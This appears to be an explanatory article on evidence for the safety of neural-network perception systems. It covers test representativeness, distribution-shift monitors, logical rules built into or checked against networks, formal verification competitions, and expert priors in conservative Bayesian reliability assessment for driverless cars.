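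The best remedy is to collect more images where the variance is largest. Replacing 980 of the 9,400 clear-day images with foggy ones would cut the standard error from 0.09 to 0.02 percentage points.

Separate failure rates for each cell also remain useful when conditions change. Pai warns that a network's miss probability can change as its inputs change. If fog became twice as common and clear days became rarer by the same amount, engineers could recalculate the example's failure rate as 0.42% without another test.

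### Differences hidden inside a cell

Both the second bound and the weighting assume that the failure rate within each cell is the same in the test data as in use. An unrecorded factor can make the two rates differ.

Suppose the detector misses 35% of people in dark coats in night fog, but only 5% of people in light ones. If half the people in the foggy test images wear dark coats, the measured failure rate is 20%. If 80% of the people the car meets in fog wear dark coats, the real rate is 29%. The overall rate in use is then 0.31%, above both the weighted estimate of 0.22% and the second bound of 0.28%, but the representativeness scores don't change.

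Engineers could record clothing and split the cell, but each kind of coat would then have only about ten of the 20 foggy images. Finer cells make the assumption more plausible but the estimates less precise. The factors most worth recording are those that both affect the failure rate and differ between the data and use, because a factor that meets only one of these conditions causes no bias.

Miller and colleagues tested networks on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to detect tumour tissue. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue, so dividing the input space into cells by tissue type alone would have hidden the problem.

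All these networks were tested on the same two sets of images, so a distance calculated from the images alone would have been the same for every network. It couldn't have shown which networks lost 45 percentage points and which lost none.

### Does distance predict a loss of accuracy?

Researchers have often found a strong correlation between distance and accuracy, especially when they created the differences artificially. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made thousands of datasets by changing the backgrounds of labelled images and applying effects such as rotation and brightness adjustment. They measured each dataset's Fréchet distance from the training data, which compares the means and covariances of the features that a network extracts. The rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.91, where −1 would mean that a greater distance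 always went with a lower accuracy.

When they used a straight line fitted to the altered datasets to predict accuracy on real ones, the typical error was 9 to 10 percentage points:

| Real dataset | Actual accuracy | Predicted from distance |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% |
| Pascal (photos) | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Caltech (photos) | 93.4% | 79.8% |
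| ImageNet (photos) | 88.8% | 83.2% |

Caltech's photos have plain backgrounds, so they differ greatly from the training photos but are easy to classify. A neural network given the means and a summary of the covariances, as well as the distance, reduced the typical prediction error to 1.5 percentage points for digits and 3 for photos. That is impressive for a prediction made without labels, but these errors are too large to be much help when the safety target is a failure rate of 0.01%.

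A larger comparison confirmed that artificial changes are the easier case. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting which models would do best on new, unlabelled data, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. One method uses the Wasserstein distance between the labels a model predicts on the new data and the true labels in its validation data. The rank correlation between this method's scores and the models' actual accuracy was 0.98 on digitally corrupted photos. On partly artificial images of waterbirds against a land background, a rare combination in the training data, the correlation was −0.96, which means the method ranked the models almost exactly backwards.

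Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains such reversals. For example, networks trained on a set of celebrity photos learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently classified blond men as not blond. Predictions were least reliable for rare combinations like these, which matter a great deal in a safety case. Nine of the ten methods worked well on a dataset where mainly the background changed, possibly because the relation between images and labels stayed much the same, which resembles the assumption behind importance weighting.

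Distance is also an unreliable guide to which images will train a good detector. In *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026) added synthetic images to the training data for three detection tasks, including pedestrians in street scenes. Many correlations between the distance measures and accuracy weakened once they accounted for the number of images added. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) even found that images more distant by several Wasserstein measures produced better detectors. The proposed remedy is to compare only images with similar composition, such as the same number and size of objects. Both studies concern training data, so they don't show how well a distance would predict a fixed detector's failure rate.

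Miller and colleagues found a much more regular relationship between a model's accuracy on familiar data and on new data. For ten pairs of datasets, the results of many models lay close to a line after a standard rescaling, with an R² of up to 0.997. The line usually differed from the line of equal accuracy, and some shifts, including Camelyon17, had no clear line. The relationship doesn't help engineers predict accuracy from distance, because they need labelled data from the new conditions to find the line.

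Distances are more useful as alarms. SafeML, a family of monitoring methods, measures the distance between the cumulative distributions of recent inputs and training data. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes earlier evidence that these distances rise as accuracy falls, but the user has to choose the distance at which to stop trusting the model. *Q-SafeML* (2025) describes setting this threshold as a remaining challenge. It also notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

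A threshold that looks strict may still be too lenient. In a traffic task described in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025), throughput and travel time worsened significantly at a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of only 0.02, when the traffic distribution had changed by 12%. At six times that distance, the change in distribution had only doubled.

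Strict thresholds have the opposite problem, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they tested alarms on 14 datasets. They used networks trained on millions of artificial tables to classify new ones, and set each alarm to go off for about 5% of unchanged batches. Maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of the distance between average features, detected at least 68% of batches from each of the seven harmful shifts. But it raised an alarm on practically every batch for five of the seven harmless shifts, including one where accuracy had risen by 9.4 percentage points.

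Their own alarm briefly retrains part of the network and checks how easily it can be made to disagree with its earlier predictions. It handled harmless shifts better but still raised many false alarms on some. More recent distances may also track loss of accuracy more closely. In *TabMF* (2026), a learned distance between tables had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average loss of accuracy, though on only nine tasks.

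Nguyen and colleagues counted a shift as harmful only if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. In the three-condition example, the failure rate quadruples but accuracy falls by only 0.16 points, so the shift would count as harmless.

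## Can expert rules be built into a network and checked?

Engineers can put an expert's rule into a network's training data, architecture, loss function or output. The network is certain to obey the rule only if the architecture, or a program that corrects the output, makes violations impossible. After training, a solver can sometimes prove that a rule holds for every input in a region. This works well for collision-avoidance advisors, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a camera-based detector, someone must first define "head" or "person" in terms a solver can handle, and the proof applies to real heads or people only to the extent that the definition describes them accurately.

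### Four places to put a rule

Informed machine learning trains models using both data and explicit prior knowledge, such as an equation, a logical rule or a simulation. In *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues surveyed the field and found four places where such knowledge enters. The table applies their scheme to a pedestrian detector.

| Where the knowledge enters | Example | Is the rule certain to hold? |
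|---|---|---|
| Training data | Simulated images of people in long coats | No |
| Architecture | The same filters at every position, because a person looks much the same on either side of the road | Only if the structure rules out violations |
| Loss function | A penalty for reporting a head without a person | No |
| Final output | A check that rejects pedestrians in mid-air, as in SMIRK | Yes, if it corrects or rejects every violation |

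A rule built into a network's architecture can be lost during training. In the 1990s, researchers translated the parts of logical rules into neurons, set the weights to match, and then trained the network on data. Because training changes the weights, the trained network may no longer follow the original rules.

For the loss function, von Rueden and colleagues give a general form. Training minimises

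λ₁ · (error on the labels) + λ₂ · (complexity of the model) + λ₃ · (violation of the rule),

where the three λ values set how much each term counts. The last term needs no labels. For example, engineers can penalise a model of a lake whenever it predicts that water gets less dense with depth, even where nobody has measured the density.

### "A head implies a person" as a penalty

Training needs a penalty that changes smoothly, but an ordinary logical rule is either true or false. Fuzzy logic solves this by allowing truth values between 0 and 1, so engineers can use a network's confidences directly.

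Suppose a detector reports a confidence h that an image contains a head and a confidence p that it contains a person. In ordinary logic, "a head implies a person" is false only if there is a head and no person. Three standard fuzzy logics extend this in different ways, and the penalty is 1 minus the truth value of the rule:

| Head (h) | Person (p) | Product: h · (1 − p) | Łukasiewicz: max(0, h − p) | Gödel: min(h, 1 − p) |
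|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the network's confidence is high for the head but low for the person, and all three penalties are high. Training can lower them by raising p, which is what the engineers want, or by lowering h. With the product version, the penalty falls by 0.9 per unit of p gained and by 0.8 per unit of h lost, so training pushes almost equally towards both changes. If the image has a "head" label, lowering h increases the label error, which counteracts the push to lower it. Unlabelled images have no label error to counteract that push, so the network can satisfy the rule by no longer detecting heads.

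In the last row, software that counts any confidence above 0.5 as a detection would output "head, no person", which breaks the rule completely, yet the Łukasiewicz penalty is only 0.10. Training may leave such a small penalty in place if doing so brings a small improvement elsewhere. Even a penalty of zero on every training image would not guarantee that the network follows the rule on new images.

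### How often driving models break written requirements

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 logical requirements to an existing dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Each box around a road user or traffic light in the videos has some of 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. Of the 243 requirements, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as a traffic light being both red and green. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses the same dataset, gives two more examples: a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left.

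The team kept only rules without exceptions. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians often don't. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards and away from the car at once, because errors in the labels contradicted it. The remaining rules still exclude all but about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

Six video networks trained without the rules broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions. The share rose to 99% when only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 counted. This is probably less serious than it sounds. One rule requires every box to be labelled as some kind of road user or traffic light, and another requires everything except traffic lights to have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly those two rules, and the average prediction broke about two. Many violations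 at high thresholds may therefore be boxes for which the network reported nothing. But all six networks also reported traffic lights that were red and green at the same time, which the choice of threshold cannot explain.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained the networks with each of the three fuzzy penalties at three weights. Accuracy usually improved a little, but the number of predictions that broke a rule never fell significantly.

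### Making a rule hold every time

Engineers can easily enforce the head rule by adding a final step that replaces the person score p with the larger of p and the head score h. The person score can then never be below the head score, so the rule holds for every image and every threshold. In the first row of the penalty table, this step raises p from 0.20 to 0.90.

The rule now holds even when the head score is wrong, so if the network mistakes a football for a head, the final step adds a pedestrian who isn't there. If this happened in 0.5% of images, the rate of false detections would rise by up to half a percentage point, while SMIRK's requirement allows 0.1% in total. The step also does nothing when the network misses both the head and the person, because an output with neither satisfies the rule.

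With 243 overlapping rules, a simple maximum isn't enough, because changing a label to satisfy one rule may break another. Giunchiglia and colleagues assign a penalty to each label change and use a standard solver to find the set of changes that satisfies all the rules with the lowest total penalty. This takes about a millisecond.

All six networks became less accurate when the solver changed as few labels as possible, but none did when it weighted each change by how reliable the network was for that label. One network had broken rules in at least 92% of its predictions. A Łukasiewicz penalty in training raised its mean average precision from 30.78 to 31.78 on a scale of 100. Correcting its output as well removed every violation but raised the score only to 31.81, so compliance with the rules is very weak evidence of how often this network is right.

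Reliability is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose a network labels the same light red with confidence 0.7 and green with confidence 0.6, and its average precision is 0.3 for red lights and 0.5 for green ones. One version of the method multiplies confidence by average precision to set the penalty for removing a label, which gives 0.21 for "red" and 0.30 for "green". The solver removes "red", so the output satisfies every rule, but the car treats the light as green. For a safety function, engineers would have to base the penalties on the harm each error could do.

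Giunchiglia and colleagues describe three other methods that enforce rules, each with its own limits. A coherent-by-construction network builds the rules into its last layer, but it must be possible to satisfy each rule by switching on a label, which excludes rules that only forbid a pair of labels. NESTER passes the network's outputs to a separate constraint program. MultiplexNet gives the network a separate output branch for each way of satisfying the rules and can handle inequalities between numbers as well as labels.

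### How a solver proves a property

If a network's design doesn't guarantee that it follows a rule, engineers can try to prove that the trained network does. Many networks consist of weighted sums followed by ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU's graph is a straight line on either side of zero, so once a solver fixes which side each ReLU's input is on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check.

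For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. The property to prove is that the output stays below 1.5.

1. **Simple ranges.** Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because it ignores that the two neurons can't both be large.
2. **Splitting.** If x is at least 0, the second neuron is 0 and the output is x. If x is below 0, the first neuron is 0 and the output is −x. In both cases the output is at most 1, so the property holds.
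3. **Linear bounds.** For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2, which is exactly 1. This proves the property without splitting, because the bounds keep the connection between the neurons.

In larger networks the linear bounds are usually too loose to prove a property on their own. Modern tools therefore combine them with splitting, a method known as branch and bound. They bound the output over the whole region, split the region into two cases if the bound isn't good enough, and repeat this for each case until they have either proved the property in all of them or found an input that breaks it. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a solver succeeds only if good bounds let it skip nearly all of them.

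### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

The solver Reluplex made this approach well known in 2017. Guy Katz and colleagues, including Julian and Kochenderfer, extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Reluplex postponed splitting as long as possible and often avoided it.

They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters, five inputs and five possible advisories. Experts had written ten properties, one of which requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. A proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated range.

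Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now solved all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, many of them in a few seconds. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter that engineers can replay. A proof covers only the advice at one moment, so it doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart over a whole flight.

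The competition also included much larger networks. These are some of the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

| Task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
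| Image recognition, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. A network's size is a poor guide to how difficult its problems are. The tool solved every problem for the network with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two-thirds of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the properties for the larger network allow only a single pixel to change, and the organisers of the transformer task had removed the easy cases in advance.

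The properties checked on the networks for aircraft parts are the closest to rules an expert would write in ordinary engineering. Collins Aerospace supplied the networks along with three kinds of property. A part's predicted life must not jump when a few sensor readings change slightly, it must move in the expected direction as the part's condition changes, and it must fall within an expected range under stated conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. Checking a rule is now routine when experts can write it in terms of sensor readings and the network is of moderate size.

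### Can engineers trust the word "proved"?

A competition result is weaker evidence than a mathematical proof that someone has checked. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a claim of proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches near the extremes, earned points for 115 ACAS Xu problems it reported as verified, although its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. On the transformer task, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its results may be correct, but ten of its answers on other tasks were counted as incorrect.

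Rounding can also cast doubt on a proof, because many solvers treat the arithmetic as exact, whereas a computer runs the network with rounded numbers. An output very close to the limit can therefore satisfy the property in the proof but break it in use, or the reverse. The organisers tightened their rules on counterexamples for 2026 for this reason. Engineers can protect a safety argument by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

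Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would matter even more as the tools become harder to review. Two researchers had the AI system Claude Code write one tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It came second, solving 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers accuracy. One network in the competition, which recognises ten kinds of object in small photos, was correct on 83.5% of them. For 66.0% of the photos, a solver could prove that changing each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps would not alter the correct answer. When the developers trained a network to withstand changes of 8 steps, it was correct on only 57.2%, with proofs for 35.5%.

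### "Pedestrian" is not a condition on pixels

The ACAS Xu properties can be formally specified because "straight ahead" can be expressed as a range of angles. "Pedestrian" has no definition in terms of pixels, so developers cannot refine requirements about pedestrians down to code, and a solver cannot check them. Faster solvers would not supply the missing definition.

The usual way around this is to start from an image that a person has already labelled and require the network's answer to stay the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. In one competition task, the network is a simplified version of the object detector YOLOv2, and at least one of its boxes must still identify the right object after any such change. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems.

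Each of these proofs covers a huge number of images that look practically identical to a person. A pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes many pixels by far more than the proof allows. An image with a proof therefore still counts as one test in an estimate of the failure probability.

Another approach is to put an image generator in front of the network. One of the competition's 2026 tasks uses a generator that produces camera images of a vehicle from the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The solver treats the two networks as one, so the property can be stated simply in terms of distance. If the requested distance lies in a small range, the estimate must lie in a slightly larger one. Of 21 such problems, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and refuted 12.

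This closes the gap only for generated images. If the generator never produces a vehicle half hidden by spray, the proof doesn't cover one. A counterexample may come from a fault in the generator, such as a vehicle drawn at the wrong distance, and someone has to look at the image to find out.

### Rules over concept detectors

Engineers can also state a rule in terms of concepts that they find in the network's own activations. Schwalbe, an author of the 2020 survey, took this route with two colleagues. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, checked the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" on two finished object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, without changing either. The method works as follows:

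1. They train a small concept detector for each of five body parts: eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. It combines the activations of one layer into a map that gives the confidence for that body part at each position.
2. At each pixel, they combine the five confidences with a fuzzy "or". In the product version, confidences of 0.8 for an arm and 0.3 for a wrist give 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.86.
3. They compare the result with the detector's confidence that the pixel belongs to a person. If that is 0.1, the rule has a truth value of 1 − 0.86 + 0.86 · 0.1 = 0.23, so the alarm value is 0.77.
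4. They average the alarm values over small windows, so that a single stray pixel has little effect, and take the highest average in the image.

An alarm should mean that the detector has missed a person whose body parts it had registered internally. The method tests individual images and doesn't prove anything about all inputs. However, it needs no labels once the concept detectors exist, so it can also run in a moving car.

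The concept detectors located body parts poorly. On Mask R-CNN, the intersection over union between predicted and true areas was 0.42 for eyes, 0.26 for legs and 0.12 for wrists. On EfficientDet it was lower for every body part.

The alarms were correspondingly weak when the aim was to catch most errors. Schwalbe and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of faulty images that raise an alarm with the share of alarms that are justified. The best scores were 0.47 for Mask R-CNN and 0.76 for EfficientDet. The paper doesn't compare these with the scores of a monitor that raises an alarm on every image. It gives the share of faulty images as 27.7%, which fits its scores for Mask R-CNN, and such a monitor would then score 0.43. For EfficientDet, the published scores suggest that about 58% of the images were faulty, in which case the monitor would score about 0.74.

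The monitor did better at finding a few clear errors. On EfficientDet, engineers could set it so that at least 95% of alarms were justified, and it still caught at least a tenth of the faulty images. In the images with the worst scores, the team found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. Engineers can test these specific cases or add them to the training data.

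### Rules in plain language

Training a concept detector takes labelled examples of every concept. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) replace these examples with captions. They use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. They check ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes, such as truck, car and ship.

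A typical rule is "if the network outputs 'truck', then 'wheels' must be stronger than 'ears'". They check it in four steps:

1. CLIP turns several captions about wheels into vectors, and their average becomes the direction for "wheels". They do the same for "ears".
2. They fit a linear map from the 512 activations before ResNet18's last layer to CLIP's vectors. On test images, the map accounts for 79% of the variance.
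3. They choose a region of activations, for instance the range that each of the 512 numbers covers across all images that the network classifies as trucks.
4. A solver searches this region for activations where the output is "truck" but "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". If there are none, the rule is proved for the region. If there are some, the solver finds the worst violation.

Each check takes at most a few seconds because the last layer and the map are both linear and the check leaves out almost the whole network. The proof starts from the activations and does not cover which images produce them.

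The region remains a weak point because some activations inside it may not correspond to any real image, so a violation there may be meaningless. New images can also fall outside the region. If 2,000 images set the range for one activation, a new image has about a 2 in 2,001 chance of falling outside that range. With 512 activations that varied independently, about 40% of new images would fall outside the range for at least one. Real activations are correlated, so the true share is probably lower, but engineers would have to measure it.

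Mangal and colleagues state that a proof is sound only relative to how they represent concepts. They checked that representation on test images and attempted proofs only for rules that held on more than 95% of the training images. One concept, "text" on trucks, did badly. They also show a photo of a plane that CLIP classified correctly and ResNet18 misclassified as a ship. After the linear map, ResNet18's activations for this photo were also classified as "ship".

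That example shows a limit of both methods. The concepts come from the same activations as the output, so the rule checks the network only against itself, not against the scene. If a branch hides a pedestrian so well that the activations contain no trace of a person, "head" and "person" are both weak, and the rule holds even though the network has missed the pedestrian.

### What a proof over concepts is worth

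The truck rule starts from the output and constrains the concepts. For a pedestrian detector, a rule of this form would address false detections by requiring "legs" to be stronger than "wheels" whenever the output is "pedestrian". A rule about missed pedestrians has to start from the concept instead, requiring the output to be "pedestrian" whenever the "head" concept is active. Solvers can handle this form too.

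Suppose a solver has proved the second rule for every set of activations in a region. The detector can then miss a person with a visible head only if the concept detector fails to register the head or the activations fall outside the region. For people with visible heads,

chance of a miss ≤ chance that the concept is inactive + chance that the activations are outside the region.

If the concept detector overlooks 5% of visible heads and another 2% of images fall outside the region, the proof guarantees a miss rate of at most 7%. A better solver can't lower this bound. Even an accurate concept detector may respond to something that accompanies heads, such as shoulders, and fail when only the head is visible above a parked car.

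To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, engineers would have to show that the two failures on the right together happen no more often than that. At 95% confidence, this takes about 30,000 independent images of visible heads without either failure. Testing the pedestrian detector directly, without any proof, would take as many images. Engineers would also have to repeat the work after retraining the pedestrian detector, because retraining changes the activations that the concept detector uses as input.

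## Can expert judgement stand in for missing test data?

Expert judgement can replace some tests if the expert has separate evidence that the model is reliable. In the worked example below, if an expert is 90% sure that a model meets a strict target, the number of tests needed falls from about 30,000 to 8,300. If the evidence justified only 50% confidence, the same 8,300 tests could leave a one-in-three chance that the safety claim is false.

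### How a judgement becomes a probability

Elicitation is the process of obtaining a probability from experts through planned questions. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a group of experts works towards a single distribution:

1. Everyone reads the same summary of the evidence.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median and quartiles.
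3. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group.
4. The experts discuss their differences and agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them.

Suppose a group of experts agrees that a detector's failure probability has a median of 3 in a million and an upper quartile of 6 in a million. If the facilitator fits a lognormal curve to these figures, it gives an 88% chance that the failure probability is below 10 in a million. But the experts gave only a 75% chance that it is below 6 in a million. The other 13 percentage points come from the shape of the curve.

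In Cooke's method, experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions to which the analyst knows the answers. Those who do well on the test questions get more weight, and the experts don't have to agree. For each question, an expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their probability distribution for the answer. Over many questions, the four resulting intervals should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did.

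Suppose two experts answer ten questions. One true answer falls outside the first expert's ranges, with counts of 1, 5, 4 and 0 in the four intervals. Four fall outside the second expert's ranges, with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2. Their scores are about 0.68 and 0.10. Cooke's method multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets 87% of the weight.

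### How good are experts at this?

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, business students gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and about 40% of the answers fell outside. Giving more weight to experts who do better on test questions helps somewhat. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke compared this method with equal weighting, using test questions held back when the weights were set. Performance weighting did better on a combined measure of calibration and precision in 26 of the 33 professional studies they examined.

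Neither result shows that anyone can judge a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. To check this with Cooke's method, the analyst would need questions such as "does this older detector fail on fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs?" Confirming one "yes" answer would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, argue that elicitation makes judgements more transparent, more reproducible and less prone to bias, but that no prior is objectively correct. They suggest basing the judgement on independent test results, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems. If several values remain defensible, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each.

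### Taking the worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference asks less of the expert than a full distribution. Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for conventional software, and Strigini, Zhao and others have extended it. The expert states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε. Many priors agree with that statement, and the analysis uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim. (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues likewise kept a set of priors, in their case on operating conditions.)

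Suppose the claim is that the failure probability is at most p, which is larger than ε, and the model passes n independent tests. A model with failure probability x passes them all with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The worst prior follows from three observations:

1. Every value up to ε satisfies the claim. These values support it least if the whole of θ sits at ε itself, where a model is least likely to pass every test.
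2. Values between ε and p also satisfy the claim, so the worst prior gives them no probability.
3. The remaining 1 − θ must then lie above p. It does the most damage just above p, because unsafe models there are the most likely to pass.

By Bayes' rule, the confidence in the claim after the tests is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

To reach a confidence c, engineers therefore need

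n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)].

With ε = 0.00001, p = 0.0001 and c = 95%, the results are:

| Expert's confidence θ | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical calculation requires 29,956 tests, so the expert's judgement reduces the number of tests only if θ is above about 56%. If θ is 95%, the expert is already confident enough and the formula requires no tests.

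The reduction in tests also shrinks as the claim approaches the expert's target, and can become an increase. For p = 0.000012, the claim needs 374,000 tests even if the expert is 90% sure, compared with 250,000 in the classical calculation. No number of tests can support a claim stricter than ε, because the expert has said nothing about how the probability is spread below it.

A complete prior chosen for convenience can be far more optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) started from a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough to claim a 99% chance of handling the next 46 inputs correctly. They then kept only the probabilities that the prior gives to three intervals and assumed the worst case consistent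 with them. The same claim then required between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free tests, depending on the intervals.

### Two kinds of 95%, and an expert who is wrong

Classical confidence describes how hard the tests are for an unsafe model to pass, whereas Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim is true, given the tests and the prior belief. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs would pass all 8,300 tests 44% of the time, so the tests alone provide only 56% classical confidence, and any further confidence comes from the expert's prior belief.

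An error in that belief leads directly to an error in the result. Suppose an assessor says that each of 1,000 models has a 90% chance of being good, where good models fail on 1 in 100,000 inputs and bad ones on slightly more than 1 in 10,000.

| | If 900 are good | If 500 are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good models that pass 8,300 tests | 828 | 460 |
| Bad models that pass | 44 | 218 |
| Share of passing models that are bad | 5% | 32% |

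The method protects against unjustified detail in the prior, but not against an overconfident choice of θ. It is conservative only for the quantity it was designed to bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the worst prior for the expected failure rate is not the worst for confidence in a limit on that rate, and that substituting one for the other gives optimistic answers. The tests must also be independent, and the 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad cites earlier results showing that small departures from independence had a significant effect.

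### When the model fails during testing

If the expert states only θ and ε, a single failure reduces the confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. This is because the expert's statement allows for a model that never fails. The worst prior puts all of θ on that possibility, which the failure then rules out.

To avoid this, the expert must also state a minimum failure probability. In the example with θ = 90%, a minimum of 1 in 10 million would allow the model to reach 95% after about 77,000 tests with one failure, compared with about 47,400 in the classical calculation. A prior that reduces the number of tests required when none fail can therefore require more extra tests after a failure than it would have saved.

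More detailed records can lower the confidence further. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Suppose the assessor has stated a minimum only for the two failure probabilities combined, and the monitor fails once. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, a long enough run of successes restores the confidence. If the log does record it, the confidence stays at zero, because the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that never fails in that way.

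The vaguer log therefore leads to the more optimistic result, even though the assessor used the worst prior in both cases. The remedy is to justify a separate minimum for each type of failure, such as one for missed pedestrians and another for false detections in a pedestrian detector.

### Application to autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues used the method to calculate how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. RAND's classical answer was 275 million miles. The expert's target was a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars meet this target needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

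The saving depends heavily on there being no deaths. The assessor also assumed a minimum rate of one death per 10¹⁵ miles, to allow for events such as a burst tyre. With that minimum and θ = 90%, the same formula gives a total of about 1.6 billion miles if one death occurs during those miles.

Zhao and colleagues also examined software updates. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million that the old version needed because the assessor is 90% sure that the old version met the target but has no such direct belief about the new one. Near-certainty that a retrained neural network is no worse than the old version is hard to justify.

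The 90% is harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods, then ask how many similar systems with similar verification later proved free of safety faults. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also adopts the method and notes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. Zhao and colleagues concede that it remains an open question how to justify beliefs strong enough for the reliability that people now want from these cars.

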